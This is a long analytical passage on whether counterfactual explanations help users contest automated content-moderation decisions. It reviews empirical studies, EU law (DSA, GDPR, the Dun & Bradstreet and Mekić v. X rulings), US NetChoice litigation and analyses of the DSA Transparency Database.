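Atreja and colleagues ran a randomised trial of real appeals with volunteer moderators on Reddit, who can ban people from their communities but must let them appeal. A banned user could send an appeal in a moment, but a moderator might spend considerable time investigating it. For four months, the researchers assigned people who appealed bans from r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users, to one of two procedures. Some used Reddit's ordinary process. The others first had to answer questions about their past behaviour and the community's rules, and moderators saw their appeals only once they had finished.

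About 70% of the people who got the questions gave up their appeals, including 91.3% of those whose appeals used toxic language. Moderators therefore reviewed only 30% of the appeals in the group that got the questions, yet they granted about as many as in the other group. This suggests that few people with winning cases gave up, although the questions may have changed who won.

The result shows why the reversal rate can be a misleading test of explanations. Suppose 100 people appeal in each of two groups and moderators grant ten appeals in each. If they review all 100 appeals in the ordinary group but only 30 in the other, the reversal rates are 10% and 33%, although the same number of people won. A counterfactual in the notice could raise the rate in the same way by discouraging people with weak cases. It could also discourage people with strong cases, who might read it as proof that the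 platform had good grounds. A fair test has to count reversals per removed post rather than per reviewed appeal.

In interviews and design sessions, r/pics moderators said that when they reviewed appeals, they checked whether the banned user had reflected on what they did and understood the community's norms. A user who shows remorse and promises to do better is asking for another chance, which is closer to recourse than to contestation. The woman at the bus stop has nothing to regret, and a reviewer who looks for remorse might hold it against her that she insists she did nothing wrong.

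The form did tell people what the moderators would consider. The researchers on the 2020 experiment had recommended this because many users don't know what to say. For the woman, a question such as "Were you quoting someone else?" would probably help more than her counterfactual, since it would prompt her to give the fact that decides her case.

No published experiment appears to have given counterfactuals to people appealing a decision and recorded whether their appeals succeeded. Two studies instead showed counterfactuals to the people who make the decisions.

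Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, recruited 283 crowd workers, about half of them Asian, to stand in for moderators. Each read 12 tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, and decided which really were, much as a reviewer does on appeal. Only six were hateful according to the dataset's labels. One group saw the tweets alone, another saw them with the most influential words highlighted, and a third saw them with the smallest edit that reversed the classifier's decision. The researchers wrote these edits by hand, because one generator distorted the tweets and ChatGPT changed them too much. They dropped a thirteenth tweet, "Shut up. Taiwan is not China", which was not hateful, because the classifier still flagged it after either of their edits.

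Counterfactuals did not help participants judge tweets correctly. The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between counterfactuals and no explanation. Participants who saw counterfactuals judged 46.5% of tweets correctly, against 47.6% with highlighted words, and both figures are below what tossing a coin would give. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant with an effect size of 0.34, but the averages and spreads it prints give only about 0.10, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

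Counterfactuals also had drawbacks. People who saw them came to agree slightly more with biased statements about China and South Korea than people who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that participants may have concluded that the edited tweets were acceptable. In one tweet that called Chinese people cowards, for example, deleting a hashtag was enough to change the classifier's decision, but the insult remained. Asian participants who saw counterfactuals also reported a larger rise in distress than non-Asian participants who saw them (4.1 points against 1.7 on a combined score for six negative feelings).

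These effects are small to moderate, and some could be due to chance because the study used five measures and made many comparisons. The participants were not professional moderators, and the tweets were chosen because the classifier was least sure about them. The tutorial also named the highlighting method but not the counterfactuals, which may have made the highlighting seem more credible. However, the counterfactual edits were written by people and checked against the classifier, so poor technical quality is unlikely to explain the result.

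Professional decision-makers gave counterfactuals even less weight. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) met by video with eight US state court judges, who averaged 16 years on the bench. All already used a risk score that recommends whether to release a defendant before trial. For each fictional defendant, a judge read the recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. The judge then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have altered the recommendation, and could revise the decision.

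The counterfactuals did not change the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook the changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Explicit coaching on how to use the information made no difference. No judge concluded that the tool was unreliable when a small change flipped its recommendation, though an appellant would need a reviewer to draw that conclusion.

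The study had only eight judges, and each had already announced a decision before seeing the counterfactual, which makes a change of mind less likely. But the judges' reaction would be just as natural for a moderator. A reviewer who learns that the woman's post would have stayed up without the slur can reply that it does contain the slur. Showing the same reviewer her report next to the insult, with almost equal scores, might work better, but nobody wrote the insult either, so the judges' objection applies there too.

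Explanations about a post's meaning have helped reviewers more. *BiasX* (2023) gave crowd workers short explanations of the social bias that a statement implies. Explanations written by experts improved their judgments of subtly toxic statements by 7.2%, and machine-written ones by 2.4%. *Explainability and Hate Speech*, by Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, found that structured explanations reduced professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%, while generic ones made no difference and moderators often ignored them. Neither study tested counterfactuals or appeals. The most likely interpretation is that reviewers, who have to decide what a post means, get more help from a statement about its meaning than from one about the classifier.

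Winning one appeal may also leave the cause of the error in place. In a workshop paper, Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Facebook's systems for enforcing its real-name policy suspended Native American users with names such as Lance Brown Eyes. He got his name back, and others appealed too, but the systems did not change until the community went to the press.

A platform could measure all four outcomes at modest cost. It could randomly give users whose posts it removes an ordinary notice, a causal explanation or a counterfactual. It could then ask a sample what they understood and how fairly they felt treated, and record who appealed and who won. Independent reviewers who did not know which notice a user had received could check whether the reversals were right. If one user in ten appeals and 30% of appeals succeed, the platform restores 3% of removed posts. To detect a rise to 3.3% at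 the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group would need about 53,000 removed posts. Facebook's automated removals for hateful conduct in the EU would supply three such groups in a little over two months. A fourth group could query the classifier directly, as Huang and Grote propose, since that idea is also supported only by argument so far.

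## What the law requires platforms to explain

No rule in the European Union or the United States appears to specifically require counterfactual explanations, but two EU regulations do require platforms to explain their restrictions. The DSA covers nearly every moderation decision and lists what a notice must contain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fewer decisions, but in 2025 the EU's highest court described a counterfactual as one possible way to explain an automated decision under it.

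### The contents of a notice

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to any service that stores what its users post, whatever its size. If the service restricts a post or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts. Demotion and cutting off payments both count as restrictions. This table lists the required contents next to invented wording for the woman at the bus stop.

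| Required content | What her notice could say |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | "We have permanently removed your post in all countries." |
| The facts and circumstances the platform relied on, including whether someone reported the post | "Your post contains this word. Nobody reported it." |
| Any use of automated means | "Our software found the post and removed it." |
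| For illegal content, the legal ground and why it applies | (Not relevant here) |
| For a breach of the terms, the rule and why the post breaks it | "Our rules forbid using this word to insult someone, and we took your post to do that." |
| The ways to seek redress | "You can complain to us, go to a certified dispute body or go to court." |

A counterfactual would fit among the facts and circumstances a platform must give. "Without this word, your post would have stayed up" identifies a fact the platform relied on, but "we removed it because of this word" is simpler. Neither statement explains to the user why her post breaks the rule. That explanation would help her most, because if the platform wrote "we took your post to insult someone," she could deny it and use the rest of her sentence to prove she was right.

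The explanation of why a post breaks the rule is also the hardest part for a classifier to supply. The classifier only scored her post and did not determine whether she was insulting anybody. A platform can supply an explanation by pasting in its policy or by having an LLM write a reason afterwards. The LLM's reason may not reflect how the classifier reached its score, but Article 17 arguably permits it, because the facts have to be the ones the platform relied on, while the explanation has to justify the result under the rule.

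Paragraph 4 also requires the notice as a whole to be as precise and specific as the circumstances reasonably allow and, in particular, to enable the user to seek redress effectively. This is the best argument in the DSA for counterfactuals. If software can find in seconds which quotation caused the removal of the 2,000-word essay, it is reasonable to expect the platform to tell the author. The same requirement favours telling the woman at the bus stop that the rule has an exception for people who recount abuse.

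Platforms do not have to give a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, roughly what most people call spam. This exclusion does not cover an honest post that a filter mistakes for spam, but the platform treats the post as spam, so its author may not be notified. Spam accounts for so many automated removals that even a low error rate could affect many people. Those affected can still complain, and their six months to do so start only when the platform informs them.

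One Dutch case shows how little a large platform might tell a user. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist, posted a link on X to a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's software hid his account from searches. He found out from other users. X lifted the restriction after five days because a review had found it unjustified, and did not tell him about that either.

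On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) held that X had breached Article 17. X relied on three messages to the user. The first was an automatic reply saying that a specialist would look at his request. The second described X's detection of child abuse material in general terms, and the court disregarded it because X could not show that the user had received it. In the third, a letter sent three months after the restriction, X identified the post and conceded that the post broke no rule, but did not state the extent of the restriction or how to seek redress. X also argued that the number of posts on its platform made such notices disproportionate. The court replied that X had not substantiated this and that a large platform should make an additional effort.

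Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called the Amsterdam District Court's ruling against X the first, to his knowledge, on Article 17 and shadow banning, which means reducing a user's reach without telling them. He also thought it was the first award of damages under the DSA. Mekić had asked for $1.87. According to Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, the court refused to order X to send a proper statement of reasons because Mekić had the information by then.

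The ruling is a weak precedent for anyone who wants a counterfactual. The case was a small claim, and X failed on such basic points that the court did not need to decide whether a notice must name the word that triggered the software. A platform could still argue that counterfactuals go beyond what is reasonably possible if it produced figures on what they would cost.

### A review without evidence

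Article 20 gives users at least six months to file an internal complaint, online and free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform then left up can complain too. Most small companies are exempt. The complaint system must make it easy to submit precise and substantiated complaints, which is hard to reconcile with a form that offers only a button.

A user needs no evidence to file a complaint. After a warning, platforms may stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones, but they owe everyone else a reasoned decision. A user in the EU therefore doesn't need an explanation to meet the triggering standard. Once she knows about the restriction, a counterfactual matters mainly for the overturn standard, which Article 20 sets out.

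The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains "sufficient grounds" to consider that the post is neither illegal nor contrary to the platform's terms, or information indicating that the user's conduct does not warrant the measure. Both tests are about the post and its author, so proving only that the classifier is unreliable satisfies neither. This matches what Freiesleben and colleagues concluded from their theorems. Overruling evidence fits the wording much better. For example, the woman's statement that she was reporting what a man said to her is a ground for considering that her post complies with the terms.

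Article 14 obliges platforms to apply their terms objectively and with due regard to users' fundamental rights. The man whose post would have stayed up with "straight" in place of "gay" therefore has evidence of a breach, in addition to any argument about the rule the platform applied.

Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not make those decisions solely by automated means. It is less clear how much staff must do themselves. A strict reading requires a person to decide each complaint, while a looser one allows an LLM to propose outcomes that staff approve in batches. The looser reading would make counterfactuals somewhat more valuable, because an appellant would have to overcome the model's verdict before a person seriously considered her case.

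Under Article 21 she can also take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body, whether or not she has complained internally. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. Both sides must engage in good faith, but Article 21 does not give the body power to order a platform to run an altered post through its classifier. The body would therefore need the platform's cooperation to compare how the classifier treats her report and the insult. In her case, though, it only needs to read her post and the published rule, which it can do without the platform's help.

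### A credit score and a right to an explanation

EU law comes closest to endorsing counterfactuals in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had used software to rate her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing.

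An Austrian court ruled that this explanation was insufficient, and the next court had to work out what the company should disclose. That court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

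The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU how to interpret two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

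In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of giving people information about an automated decision is to enable them to contest it, so they have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the GDPR did not require anyone to tell people which data mattered, but that reading is no longer safe after the judgment.

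The Court rejected the expert's approach in part. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For profiling like that in the case, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The Court of Justice favours counterfactual explanations more strongly in its press release than in its judgment. In the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it says that giving one "could in particular be appropriate", which sounds like advice to companies. The judgment, which is the binding text, only allows a national court to accept a counterfactual as sufficient, among other options. A company could cite the judgment to argue that it owes a user only a counterfactual, even a useless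 one. The user could answer that an explanation that doesn't help her contest the decision defeats the purpose on which the Court based the right to an explanation.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. CK had received an account that did not match what happened to her, and the Court held that the company must explain how it reached the actual result. A plausible reason that an LLM gives after its verdict would not meet this standard if it did not describe what led to the verdict, though it might be acceptable under Article 17 of the DSA. The Court also separated explanations from checks on the data. A person who wants to check her data can ask for the data themselves, which is close to what Huang and Grote propose for Aisha, whose mortgage application failed because of a wrong debt figure.

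### From credit scores to posts

This judgment applies to a removed post only if the decision to remove it concerns personal data, rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the user. Mekić brought a second case under the GDPR, and Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the same court under its Dutch name, considered these points on 4 July 2024.

Personal data are the easiest of the three. EU courts define them broadly enough to include opinions and assessments about a person, and a post tied to an account is information about the account holder. The court in Mekić's case treated X's internal log of actions taken on his account, called Guano, as personal data. Companies and associations have no such right for their own pages, though they have rights under the DSA.

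X argued that its decision was not fully automated because people had chosen the detection system's parameters. The court disagreed, because nobody had intervened in the decision to restrict this account. It held that human involvement begins when a person with the authority to change the decision assesses it, taking all the relevant data into account. By that test, a moderator's approval of a queue of removals without reading the posts would not count as human involvement. The Court of Justice had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A classifier's score may likewise be an automated decision if a moderator nearly always follows it, although SCHUFA concerned a score passed from one company to another.

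Significance is harder to establish. The court found that the restriction affected Mekić's work by reducing the reach of an account he used professionally. It added that X might report a suspected offence to a US child protection organisation, which could lead to his exclusion from the US. The court found no proof that X had made such a report, so this part of its reasoning relied on a risk.

The woman at the bus stop has a weaker case. EU guidelines cited by the court require an effect large enough to deserve attention, for example because it lasts or changes someone's choices. Losing one post on a private account may not qualify, although she could argue that the platform silenced her about abuse. A user who loses the account she earns her living from would probably qualify. Users are therefore most likely to be entitled to a GDPR explanation when they have the most at stake.

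The sentence about variations in the data is also limited to profiling, which the GDPR defines as evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as reliability or behaviour. A reputation score or a record of earlier violations is used to evaluate a person, while a classifier that reads one post evaluates only the text. "Your account would not have been suspended without the violation from March" is therefore closer to what the Court had in mind than "without this word, your post would have stayed up". Applying the sentence to posts requires an analogy that the Court has not drawn.

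The Amsterdam court ordered X to give Mekić information that was useful for contesting the decision, such as the factors X had considered, and complete enough for him to understand the reasons. Unlike the woman, he could learn something from this, because for three months he did not know which post was responsible. The court did not ask for a counterfactual, but "Without this word, your account would have stayed visible" would have shown him at once that the software had mistaken a criticism of a law for an offence.

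According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, a court in Ghent, Belgium, similarly held that Meta had breached the GDPR in a shadow-banning case because it had not disclosed the automated decision-making, its logic or its expected consequences. Users whose cases fall outside Article 22 may also have an argument for disclosure, since the GDPR requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. Metikoš (2023) noted that lawyers disagree on whether the duty extends to other automated decisions.

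### Trade secrets and the fear of evasion

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to give further details because of trade secrets, and Austrian law generally allowed such refusals. The Court of Justice ruled that a country may not settle the question in advance for every case. A company that considers information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person sees. This resembles the proposal to show a classifier's scores to an independent reviewer but not to the appellant, except that the authority or court decides what to withhold instead of the platform.

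X raised the same defence against Mekić. The district court called X's arguments too general and noted that Mekić had never asked for the algorithm, which he would have had no right to obtain. It ordered X to answer within a month or pay €4,000 for each day after that. X then released its internal notes on his account but blacked out large parts of them. In March 2025 a court refused to lift the penalty. The law firm Pinsent Masons has covered the dispute.

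The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, after reading the unredacted notes. Its judgment, as described in ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), is the closest thing to a legal test of the gaming objection. X argued that disclosing its moderation and spam labels would help people circumvent its systems. The judges asked how showing these labels to this user would do that, and found that X had shown only a general risk. They let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bots could learn from them how fast the system reacts, and said that giving the day was enough. X could also omit employees' names.

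By this standard, a platform refusing to give a counterfactual would have to say what abusers would learn from it that they don't already know. That would be difficult if the counterfactual replaced a slur with "a name", and easier if it revealed how many reports lead to a removal. But Mekić's labels described his own account, so the appeal court did not have to rule on counterfactuals, which describe how the model would treat a different text.

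Dutch members of parliament asked the government whether the ruling changed the law. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, State Secretary Van Bruggen (2026) answered that the ruling applied the existing right of access without reinterpreting it, and that grounds for refusal succeed only in exceptional circumstances. According to ICTRecht, the Court of Justice specified on 19 March 2026 when a company may refuse even a first access request as excessive.

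This route is far too slow for someone who wants a post back. The restriction on Mekić's account lasted five days, and the appeal ruling came two and a half years later. X had reversed the error before he filed either case. He won information about how X had treated his account, which is more useful to journalists, researchers and later claimants than to someone waiting for a post to be restored.

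### Proposed changes and the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, among other laws, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the package's progress. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, and to state that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for platforms to justify automated moderation under their terms, but people would keep the right to contest decisions.

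Member states objected to much of the package. Their first compromise draft dropped the change to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed the deletion. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so posts would remain covered. Negotiations can begin once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two agree, the current Article 22 applies.

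The EU's AI Act of 2024 also contains a right to an explanation, but it does not cover content moderation. Under Article 86, a person can ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers only systems on a list that includes hiring, credit and access to public services, but not content moderation. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. The amending regulation that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, recorded by Digital Policy Alert, was meant to simplify the Act's implementation, so it is unlikely to have extended the right to content moderation.

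### What a right to contest needs

Well before the Court of Justice ruled, legal scholars were debating how much explanation a right to contest requires. Bayamlıoğlu (2022), in *The Right to Contest Automated Decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats Article 22 as a guarantee of due process and derives transparency duties from it. On this view, we should first ask what a person needs to argue against a decision, and then require that information. The Court reasoned in the same order. This approach counts against putting a standard counterfactual in every moderation notice, because users need different information. Mekić needed to know which post was responsible, and the woman at the bus stop needs to know the exception to the rule.

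Maxwell and Dumas (2023) reach a compatible conclusion in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, a study of the explanation duties scattered across EU law. They argue that what makes an explanation good depends on its purpose, audience and setting, and recommend that the Commission issue guidelines to harmonise what counts as meaningful. On this view, a counterfactual could suit an investigator looking for discrimination but not a user whose post quoted a slur. However, platforms would then decide what suits the user, and as the work on cherry-picking found, outsiders would struggle to detect a self-serving choice.

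Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. They classify ways of contesting a decision by whether the law sets detailed rules or open standards, and by whether it gives people only procedural rights or substantive ones too. In those terms, the GDPR's right to contest is an open standard about procedure. It lets a person contest a decision but does not specify how, or on what grounds she should win.

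The DSA, which the EU adopted after their article appeared, is far more detailed on procedure, but on substance it mostly refers back to the platform's own terms. Whether a counterfactual can win an appeal therefore depends a good deal on those terms. The counterfactual shows that a feature changed the outcome, but an appeal also needs a rule under which the feature should not have counted. Discrimination law provides that rule for the word "gay", and the platform's exception for recounting abuse provides it for the quoted slur. If the platform deleted that exception from its terms, the woman would have the same counterfactual but almost no case.

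### The United States

American courts have instead considered whether a duty to explain interferes with the platform's own freedom of speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content and required them to give individual users explanations. Texas required platforms to state the reason for a removal and offer an appeal. Florida required a "thorough rationale" within seven days and allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued in both states.

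Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether states can require platforms to explain their moderation decisions. The Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's requirement was probably unconstitutional because the burden would discourage platforms from moderating at all. It noted that YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas requirement.

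In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals courts' judgments because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. It told the lower courts to ask, for each service, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression, a test that goes back to *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. The Court did not decide whether either explanation requirement passes this test. Both appeals courts sent the cases back to the trial courts to establish facts such as which services the laws cover and what compliance involves.

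A counterfactual might do better under this test than a written rationale, because software could generate it at little cost and it would be a factual statement about the platform's system. A rationale makes the platform defend a contested opinion about what is hateful, which can raise a separate constitutional problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because this compelled them to speak on controversial matters. No court seems to have applied either line of reasoning to counterfactuals.

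The spread of LLMs may weaken the platforms' position. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an LLM to decide what is hateful and remove it. If not, a duty to explain those removals would place less of a burden on protected speech.

For now, the argument in the United States is about how much it costs services of very different sizes to explain each removal. X claimed before the court in Amsterdam that notices were disproportionate, but gave no figures of this kind.

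## What platforms' statements of reasons contain

In 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over 180 days in its public Transparency Database. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) gives a total of more than 4.7 billion for 16 November. The entries are copies of the statements platforms owe their users, with personal data removed, so anyone can look up how platforms explain single decisions.

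### The form and the bus stop post

Platforms submit every statement on the same 35-field form. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what each field may contain. The table fills in the main fields for the woman's post. The phrases in quotation marks are invented but follow platforms' general style.

| Field | What the platform can enter | Entry for her post |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal, demotion, age limit, label and others, with separate fields for payments, service and account | Removal of content |
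| Ground | Illegal, or incompatible with the platform's terms | Incompatible with the terms |
| Rule | Up to 500 characters | "Hate speech policy" |
| Why the post breaks the rule | Up to 2,000 characters | "This content violates our hate speech policy." |
| Category | One item from a fixed list of violations | Illegal or harmful speech |
| Facts relied on | Up to 5,000 characters | "Our systems detected a violation." |
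| How the platform came across it | Own initiative, or a notice from a user, a trusted flagger (a body with official status for reporting illegal content) or someone else | Own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not | Fully |

Other fields give the type of content, the countries and the dates. None of the 35 fields is meant for a score, a threshold, the passage at issue or a counterfactual. The woman would not learn from this entry that the classifier gave her post 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80, that the slur accounted for most of the score, or whether the words "a man called me" affected it. She would also not learn what kind of software was used, because a match with a stored file, a classifier's score and an LLM's reading of the policy are all recorded as "yes" under automated detection, although she would have to dispute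 each of them differently.

The two long text fields could hold all of this. The sentence "If you had written 'a name' instead of this word, your post would have stayed up" takes 81 of the 7,000 characters, so a platform could publish counterfactuals without any change to the form. It could also tell her something more useful, such as "The post contains a slur in a sentence that reports what another person said." This contains no personal data, and anyone who had to write it would probably notice that the rule allows such reports.

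The European Commission offers the data in full and "light" files. The light files leave out both the facts and the explanation of why the content broke the rule, so even researchers may never see these fields.

### What platforms write in the text fields

Brandes lists ten questions that a record must answer if a reader who has nothing else is to explain a decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The form has dedicated fields for four of the answers: what material the platform considered, who or what decided, under which rule, and with what result. It has room for part of the answer to two more. It has no field for why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

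For counterfactuals, the form's most important omission is the information needed to repeat the decision. It has no fields for the model's version, instructions or threshold, which a reviewer would need to test the claim about "a name".

Brandes also examined 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, 23 of them from 2 November 2026. In 18 of them, no text field said why the item fell under the rule. If only a statement of fact about the item itself counts, the number rises to 24. The one statement that passed on both readings named two permissions that a browser extension asked for but did not use. Its developer can work out the counterfactual without a model, because the extension would presumably have been acceptable without those permissions. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another said that it did not know the date of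 the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through.

This is a small study by a single researcher, who also devised the ten questions. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it. Each platform contributes one statement, so a national marketplace counts as much as Reddit.

*Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Eßer and Spanakis, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a much larger collection from a single platform, about 1.2 billion TikTok statements. It examines the field that should explain why the content broke the rules. One text, about harassment and trolling, appears in over 36% of the statements, and the ten most common texts cover more than 85%. TikTok therefore gave the same explanation for more than 430 million decisions, so that explanation can't identify the word, image or sentence that mattered in each one.

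### Whether the user's own notice says more

These studies used the copies of statements in the public database, and the notices sent to users may be fuller. A notice can show the user the post, and the law requires it to explain how to seek redress, but the database form has no field for redress. In 98% of the ratings that Eßer and Spanakis collected, the rater found a TikTok statement unclear about redress. That result reflects the missing field and may show nothing about the notices.

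The German civil rights group GFF (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte) alleges that the notices are no better. It filed its *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2025) with the Irish media regulator on behalf of Patrick Kelleher, a Facebook user and digital rights campaigner. According to the complaint, people often cannot tell why Facebook removed a post, and when they ask, Facebook replies late or gives no further detail. As evidence, GFF attached Facebook's database entries from thirteen categories, from self-harm to intellectual property. All of them cite section 3.2 of Facebook's terms, which bans everything "unlawful, misleading, discriminatory, or fraudulent" and any breach of the company's other policies. In a parallel case, GFF's *Complaint DSA TikTok* makes the same legal argument against TikTok.

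Part of GFF's argument holds whatever Facebook's notices to users contain. Platforms must submit the statement they gave the user, leaving out only personal data. If Facebook's notices are as vague as its entries, they fail to explain the decision, and if they are more specific, the entries are incomplete. GFF adds that a platform can identify which part of a post it objects to, and whether it considers that part an insult, without revealing personal data. This is surely right for a single slur, but a long quotation from somebody's essay could identify the author, so the public copy might reasonably contain less than the notice.

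GFF is an advocate in this dispute, and its examples come from the database too. The uninformative notices that Danny Mekić and Francie Latour received fit its account, but their cases became known because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them what a typical notice looks like.

### Linking a statement to a clause

If a platform cites only a whole policy, software can try to work out which clause it meant. Eßer and Spanakis treat this as a search problem:

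1. They combined five TikTok policy documents and had GPT-4.1 split them into 124 passages, each on one topic.
2. They took the explanation in a TikTok statement as the search query.
3. Several programs ranked the 124 passages by how well they fitted it.
4. They compared the rankings with the choices of legal research assistants, two for each of 100 statements.

The best program combined an ordinary keyword search with OpenAI's embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. For each passage it computed

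$$S = \alpha\, S_{\text{keyword}} + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{embedding}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$, so the embeddings counted for four fifths of the score.

| Method | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search and embeddings combined | 71% | 89% |
| Keyword search alone | 58% | 82% |
| Embeddings alone | 56% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, giving one answer | 40% | |
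| GPT-4.1, giving one answer | 25% | |

The 71% is probably a little high, because Eßer and Spanakis tried several values of $\alpha$ on the same 100 statements and this was the best result. The legal assistants also disagreed a good deal, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.243, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the statements are so vague that several passages fit them equally well, and no search method can tell which one TikTok meant.

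A link of this kind could help the woman at the bus stop more than her counterfactual would. It might take her from "This content violates our hate speech policy" to the clause on slurs, where she could read that the platform allows people to recount abuse. That works only if the exception is in the same passage as the rule.

But the program only compares two texts by the platform. It doesn't use her post or the classifier, so at best it identifies the rule that the platform says it applied. She cannot learn from it whether a word, a match with a stored file or many user reports led to the removal, and everyone who received the same stock explanation would get the same link.

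Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, analysed whole policies instead of individual statements of reasons. They had GPT-4.1 read 447 policy documents from 31 large services and assign each passage to the database's categories of violation. The model did poorly when compared with a human annotator's labels for 75 passages. Only 29.8% of the categories it assigned matched the annotator's (precision), and it found 42.5% of the categories the annotator had chosen (recall). There was only one annotator, who had no legal training, so some of the apparent errors may be the annotator's.

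Their stronger evidence is the form's design. The catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has its own keywords for nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform that removes the bus stop post could truthfully tick either "Illegal or harmful speech" or the catch-all, and the form has no instruction on which to prefer. GPT-4.1, which has none of a platform's incentives to hide its reasons, used the catch-all for 21.4% of its assignments, more than any other category. Ranucci and colleagues conclude that the form's design is probably one cause of vague reporting, alongside whatever incentives platforms have. Platforms also report the catch-all more often than any other category, by the Commission's count.

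### Whether the entries are accurate

Many entries also conflict with what the same platforms publish elsewhere. Large platforms must publish transparency reports with total figures for their moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), the most thorough comparison so far, compares 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the reports of the eight platforms that submitted them. The two middle columns of the table below count actions that a platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, and should match. The last column gives the typical time between a decision and its arrival in the database.

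| Platform | Database | Transparency report | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 0.8 days |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 0.8 days |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | Almost none |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 17.6 days |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | 1 day |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | Almost none |
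| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | Almost none |
| X | None | 20.9 million | 30.9 days |

X submits statements only for illegal content, so posts it removes for breaking its terms have no public entry. Trujillo and colleagues cannot say which of the two sources is right, or why they differ. Platforms may count differently or run separate reporting systems, and researchers could not see an action that a platform left out of both sources. The delays in the database don't show that users got their notices late.

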